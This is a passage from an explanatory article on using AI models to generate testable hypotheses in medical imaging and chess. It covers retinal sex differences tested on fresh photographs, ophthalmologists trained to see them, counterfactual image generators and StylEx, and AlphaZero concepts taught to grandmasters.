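| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover, upper quarter near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 (failed) |
| More vessel cover, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 (failed) |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed (failed) |
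| More vessel cover, lower quarter near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed (failed) |

All nine differences shrank, most of them a great deal, because chance had inflated them in the first test, as it had the top ten measurements in the blood test. If Delavari and colleagues had stopped there, they would have reported four differences that probably don't exist or are too small to matter, and greatly overstated most of the others.

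Two of the five that survived only just passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048, and the first three in the table measure nearly the same thing. Both sets of test photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital, so the second test could not rule out patterns specific to that hospital's patients or cameras. The darker ring has some outside support, because Yamashita and colleagues had found stronger green and blue tones around the disc in young Japanese women than in men.

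### What the eye doctors could do afterwards

Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people who had never worked with such photographs. Before the training, everyone saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing. The training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%.

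The paper's seemingly very large effect size for the ophthalmologists, d = 2.63, is their gain of 14.3 percentage points divided by the typical spread between their scores, about 5.4 points. It shows that the doctors improved consistently, but not that they became good at the task. Chance alone spreads scores on a test of 100 pairs by nearly 5 points, so a longer test would have reduced the spread and given a larger d even if the doctors had improved no more.

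The share of correct choices is easier to interpret. The doctors picked the man's eye from a random pair 65.9% of the time, which can be compared directly with a network's AUC, because AUC is the probability that the network would pick correctly from such a pair. Dieck and colleagues' two results are for single photographs, so the table converts them by assuming that the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width.

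| Who or what made the choice | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Quiz participants (Dieck and colleagues) | about 56% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues, on two test sets | 66% and 73% |
| Weighted sum of clinical measurements (Yamashita and colleagues) | 78% |
| Network of Dieck and colleagues | about 91% |
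| Network of Korot and colleagues | 93% |
| Networks of Poplin and colleagues | 97% |

After training, the doctors still misjudged one pair in three, while the best networks misjudged about one in 33. The groups used different photographs, so small differences in the table mean little, but this gap is far too large to come from the choice of photographs alone.

The doctors' eyesight is probably not the main obstacle. If the five confirmed differences were independent, a computer that measured them perfectly and added them up would have an AUC of about 0.65. Counting only one of the three overlapping vessel measurements lowers this to about 0.62. People therefore did at least as well as the differences they had learned would allow. They may also have learned something from the 50 practice pairs that nobody had put into words, or the test pairs may have been easier than the photographs used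 to measure the differences.

Most of the gap between the doctors and the network that reached an AUC of 0.97 existed before the doctors were taught. The hypotheses came from a weaker network, which had an AUC of about 0.7 and was trained on roughly 540 times fewer images. Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as this weaker network, which fits their idea that people learned everything it had learned. But two observers can get the same score and be right about different eyes, so to show that people had learned the network's pattern, the researchers would also have to check whether both made their mistakes on the same pairs.

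Years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study by Biederman and Shiffrar on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that professionals take years to acquire. Novices did as well as the professionals once the researchers explained one simple distinguishing feature to them. In such cases, the hard part is finding the feature, and people can then learn to see it quickly.

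### Altering an image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image shows what would have to be different for a classifier to change its answer, which a heat map does not show. Usually a second network, an image generator, alters a photograph until the classifier's answer changes, and experts then try to name what changed in the image.

*Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to diabetic macular edema, a swelling near the fovea that can cause blindness. Doctors diagnose it reliably from a three-dimensional scan. When they have only an ordinary fundus photograph, they look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat. A network trained to copy the doctors' reading of photographs had an AUC of 0.74. A network of the same design, trained on photographs labelled from the scans, reached 0.85,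 so it must have been using information in the photographs that doctors were not.

To find out what, the researchers trained a generator with two functions. One function, g, turns a healthy photograph x into one that seems to show the disease, and the other, f, turns a diseased photograph y into a healthy one. Training rewards realistic results and penalises

|f(g(x)) − x| + |g(f(y)) − y|

so a photograph that goes through both functions should come out as it went in. This discourages the generator from changing anything unrelated to the disease. A generator can still cheat by hiding information in pixel changes that nobody would notice. The researchers therefore checked the altered images with a classifier that had played no part in training the generator. If the generator swapped the classes perfectly, this classifier's AUC would drop from 0.85 to 0.15.

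A single pass through the generator changed the photographs too little for people to see every difference, so the researchers applied it up to four times in a row to exaggerate the changes. The generator added or removed hard exudates, as expected, but it also brightened the area around the fovea in the "diseased" versions and darkened it in the "healthy" ones.

They then tested this observation without the generator. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea in each photograph, calculated the average red, green and blue in each circle, and gave these 30 numbers to a small neural network.

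| Information used to predict the disease | AUC |
|---|---|
| Presence of hard exudates | 0.741 |
| 30 colour averages | 0.763 |
| Both | 0.822 |
| Network given the photograph | 0.847 |

The colour averages close about three-quarters of the gap between the exudates and the full network. This is much stronger evidence than the altered pictures alone, because anyone can calculate an average colour without trusting a generator. However, the figures all come from one collection of photographs, and the experiment tested measurements rather than people. Doctors may find the brightening too faint to judge by eye.

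### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

A generator that changes several things at once makes it hard to tell which of them matters. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with StylEx, a generator with many separate controls. During training, StylEx learns to redraw each image so that it looks like the original and the classifier gives it the same output. Software then moves one control at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists describes how each of these controls changes the image and suggests why that change might help the classifier.

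The researchers tried this on eight tasks with photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some of the changes StylEx made were signs that doctors already use, such as the spokes that a common type of cataract forms in the lens. Others reflected how people live or how hospitals work. Thicker eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, probably because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

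In another case, a pale ring around the cornea made the model less likely to predict poorly controlled diabetes. The panel had expected the opposite, because the ring is a sign of age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. As with asthma and pneumonia, the model may have found a real pattern in the records that would mislead doctors.

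For sex, StylEx made the blood vessels behind the retina more visible in "male" eyes. Lang and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested the reverse, and their panel wondered whether the men and women in the data differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. But Yamashita and colleagues had measured a similar difference in Japanese children and young adults. The boys' retinas tended to be more tessellated, meaning the vessels behind them show through more clearly. The two groups used different methods, but neither result shows why the difference exists.

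Sometimes the experts on the panel could clearly see a change in an animation but had no name for it and could not describe or explain it.

### Whose pattern is it?

The main problem with all such pictures is that a change may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If a generator has learned that people with a certain disease are usually old, it may add wrinkles whenever it adds signs of the disease, even if the classifier ignores wrinkles. Testing one control at a time helps, but a single control can still change two features at once, and the classifier may respond to only one of them.

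Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another, and they propose a method without a generator. To alter a brain scan that a classifier labels healthy, their software finds the most similar scan labelled diseased. It then looks up the smallest group of pixels in the diseased scan that still produces the answer "tumour" when the rest are masked. Finally, it shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy scan step by step towards the values in that group until the classifier's answer changes. If the patch is too small, the software tries a larger one.

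The method succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 photographs of skin, within fairly strict limits on how much an image could change. With looser limits, generators changed the answer more often on the skin photographs, but they altered the images much more. One generator's images resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned only one way to change the answer. This supports the doubt about generators, at least for that design.

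But a small change that alters the answer may mean nothing to a doctor. The adversarial examples that make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon also stay very close to the original image. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit classifiers, not to show what a disease looks like. An auditor would want to know that a meaningless grey patch can produce the answer "tumour", but a doctor could not learn to recognise tumours from it. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

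### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The most ambitious attempt at teaching used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for ideas that even the best players might not know.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. Instead of using a sparse autoencoder, they started from particular choices between moves. They took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and recorded its activity a⁺ along the preferred line and a⁻ along the rejected one. They then searched for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

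v · a⁺ ≥ v · a⁻

at each step along the two lines. This gives many candidates, so they applied two filters. For teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept, and kept the concept only if this student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. For novelty, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's own games than from human games.

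Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to show the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The lesson consisted of examples, so nobody had to put a concept into words. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe all four as current or former world champions and call the study preliminary.

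If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving. All four received the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just from practising on such unusual positions. A comparison group that practised without the lesson could show this, but very few world champions are available to recruit. It would be easier to repeat the experiment with several hundred strong club players, although an idea that is new to them might be familiar to a grandmaster.

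### Hypotheses from the model, tests on fresh data

In both the retinal studies and the work on macular edema, researchers use an explanation to form a hypothesis about something they can measure, then measure it in cases they did not use to form the hypothesis. The explanation does not have to be faithful to the model for this to work. Delavari and colleagues made their heat maps partly with guided backpropagation, which had failed both tests by Adebayo and colleagues. That failure matters little for the five differences that passed the researchers' second test, because the evidence for them comes from the 400 photographs, not from the maps.

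It matters much more when the second step is missing. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to predict sex from photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. The AUCs were 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps made in the same way as before highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and larger vessels in men. They suggest that women may be at greater risk of macular edema and men of proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new vessels grow.

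The researchers present this as an untested hypothesis. They cannot test it with these photographs because they matched the men and women for disease severity, which removes much of the difference in risk that they would want to measure. The maps also show only where the networks found evidence of sex, and that evidence may have nothing to do with diabetes.

Researchers have begun to explore possible uses for the measured differences between men's and women's healthy eyes. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) turned such measurements into a score from 0 to 1 for how masculine or feminine a retina looks, and examined how the score relates to health and smoking in 1,653 healthy eyes. People chose the measurements in this score, so it does not confirm what Delavari and colleagues inferred from their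 networks. Researchers could test the hypothesis about diabetes without a neural network, by following men and women with the disease for several years and recording which complications each person develops.
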